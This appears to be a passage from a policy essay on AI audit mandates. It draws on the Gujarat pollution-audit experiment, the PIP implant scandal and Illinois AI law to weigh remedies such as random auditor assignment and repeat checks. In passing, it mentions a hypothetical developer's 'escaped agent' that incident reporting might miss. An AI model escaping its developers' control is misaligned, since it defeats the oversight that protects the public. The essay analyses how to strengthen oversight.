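The best evidence that auditors change their findings to please clients comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an Indian state where certain heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them, and X replaced the auditor that had criticised it, but neither example shows that auditors changed their findings.

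Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator. Under the existing rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. The rules also set standard ways of measuring pollution and a fixed format for reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

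The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- **Repeat checks.** Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

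To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to plants that had kept it, without telling the auditors beforehand.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Share of auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Share of engineers' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

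"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for dust, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might change less where a bad result carries little penalty or, as in New York City, none.

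Gujarat already had a common procedure for measuring pollution, so having one doesn't by itself keep auditors honest. But it let the engineers repeat a reading and expose a false one. AI audits often can't be checked this way, because two honest auditors can get different scores from the same model. The experiment also did nothing about plants that avoided the system. Roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, some claiming exemption, and the share was similar in both groups.

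### Vague duties and favourable reports

American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty if the law gave no fair notice of what it required. NetChoice's complaint that Illinois's auditors have no recognised standards could lead to such a challenge, but so far it is only an argument. The compelled-speech rulings do little to support it, because they weren't based on a lack of auditing methods. Illinois could probably defend its 30-day publication deadline against a claim of vagueness, but it would have more trouble defending a fine for choosing the wrong auditing method.

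An enforcer that ignores audit reports can also face a lawsuit. In Gujarat, companies asked the state's high court to scrap the audit requirement because the regulator was not following up on the reports. The companies lost, but their complaint was largely true. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave most of them only a formal review.

If Cedar's auditor wrongly confirmed that both teams had tested the model, the report could support a good-faith defence of the false announcement. The report wouldn't protect managers who knew the truth. It also wouldn't excuse the missing test, because the good-faith defence doesn't cover a breach of the framework.

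Legislators could make this defence much stronger. Under a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the state would treat a developer as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. The bill would also protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. Under such a rule, Cedar could use its paperwork to defeat a victim's claim even if nobody had checked whether Cedar followed it.

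### Which remedies would help

Duflo and colleagues tested their four changes in Gujarat as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat checks do less good if companies still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients.

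Random assignment removes that attraction, but it needs a pool of auditors who can all do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and a lottery might send a biosecurity group to judge a company's defences against hackers. If the state assigned evaluators, as California's AB 1 proposes, officials could match them to the work and exclude those with conflicts of interest.

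Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Illinois will collect yearly fees from large developers to cover the cost of administering its law. Legislators could add the cost of audits to those fees, though they would have to change the clause requiring each developer to hire its own auditor. A flat fee suited Gujarat's plants, which were fairly similar, but AI companies differ much more. A fee that was too low would give auditors the same reason to skip work as the old Gujarat prices did.

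Repeat checks look the most promising. If officials independently recheck 20% of results, they have about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of ten falsified results. With only about six large developers, rechecking 20% of whole audits would mean about one a year, so officials would do better to recheck a few tests within every audit. The company would have to keep the exact model version, the prompts and the result of every attempt. A second examiner could then recalculate Cedar's impact ratio, repeat the biological weapons test or ask to see the second team's results. Repeat checks are much less useful for an opinion on whether managers have enough authority, since another competent auditor might reasonably disagree.

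Holding auditors liable is slow and requires an injured person who can sue. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a French appeals court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each. If 20,000 claimants received that average, the total would be about €330 million. Liability on that scale would make an audit firm more careful, but it might also lead small nonprofits to stop doing audits. Few firms could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Illinois's act gives victims no right to sue over violations, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

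Public inspection could catch careless auditors before anyone gets hurt. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Inspectors would need the auditors' records, however, and Illinois lets developers stop auditors from taking notes or keeping copies. Gujarat's results support having inspectors repeat some of the measurements, because an inspector who only reads the file could miss an invented figure in a tidy report.

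Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts another's audits. This would spare companies repeated audits, but a poor audit would then affect every jurisdiction that accepted it. TÜV's approval let PIP sell its implants throughout the EU, and Schmitt received hers in a German clinic. Recognition is therefore safer for test results that officials can check than for an auditor's overall opinion. Accepting a company's promise to follow EU rules, as the separate Illinois bill would, is riskier still, because nobody has to verify the promise.

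### Enforcing the law without a common procedure

Critics of audit mandates can reply that states already have simpler tools: requiring companies to tell the truth, making them report incidents, and having the government test models itself. Illinois's attorney general could punish Cedar's false announcement without an audit if an employee reported it, and the act bars retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks. The state can also fine a developer that reports a serious incident late, even without an agreed audit procedure.

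The PIP case gives this view some support. France's public health products agency found the wrong gel during an inspection on 16 and 17 March 2010, after TÜV had approved the company for years. The agency had received information about possible problems the year before, so it knew where to look. The European Commission has comparable powers over AI, since it can demand access to a model and test it without relying on the company's auditor.

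Each of these tools has gaps. A ban on false statements doesn't cover a company that promises nothing specific, and it can't be enforced until someone discovers the lie. Incident reporting depends on how the law defines an incident, which is why Illinois might never hear of Cedar's escaped agent. Government testing requires enough staff. Gujarat's high court introduced private audits in 1996 because official inspections seemed to be failing, and the regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. AI regulators have far fewer companies to watch, but the EU's evaluation unit is small, and a single model can take a team weeks to examine.

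The critics are right that enforcers shouldn't wait for an auditing standard before they pursue false statements, missing reports and concealed incidents. But audits can make this enforcement more effective by uncovering false statements that no employee reports. Illinois's attorney general could announce in advance which records an adequate audit should examine, such as the company's list of promised tests, proof that it ran them and the result of every attempt. Courts wouldn't have to accept this guidance, but companies would find it harder to argue that they had no warning. If Cedar broke the law and agreed to settle, the state could write a specific audit method into the settlement, which would bind only Cedar.
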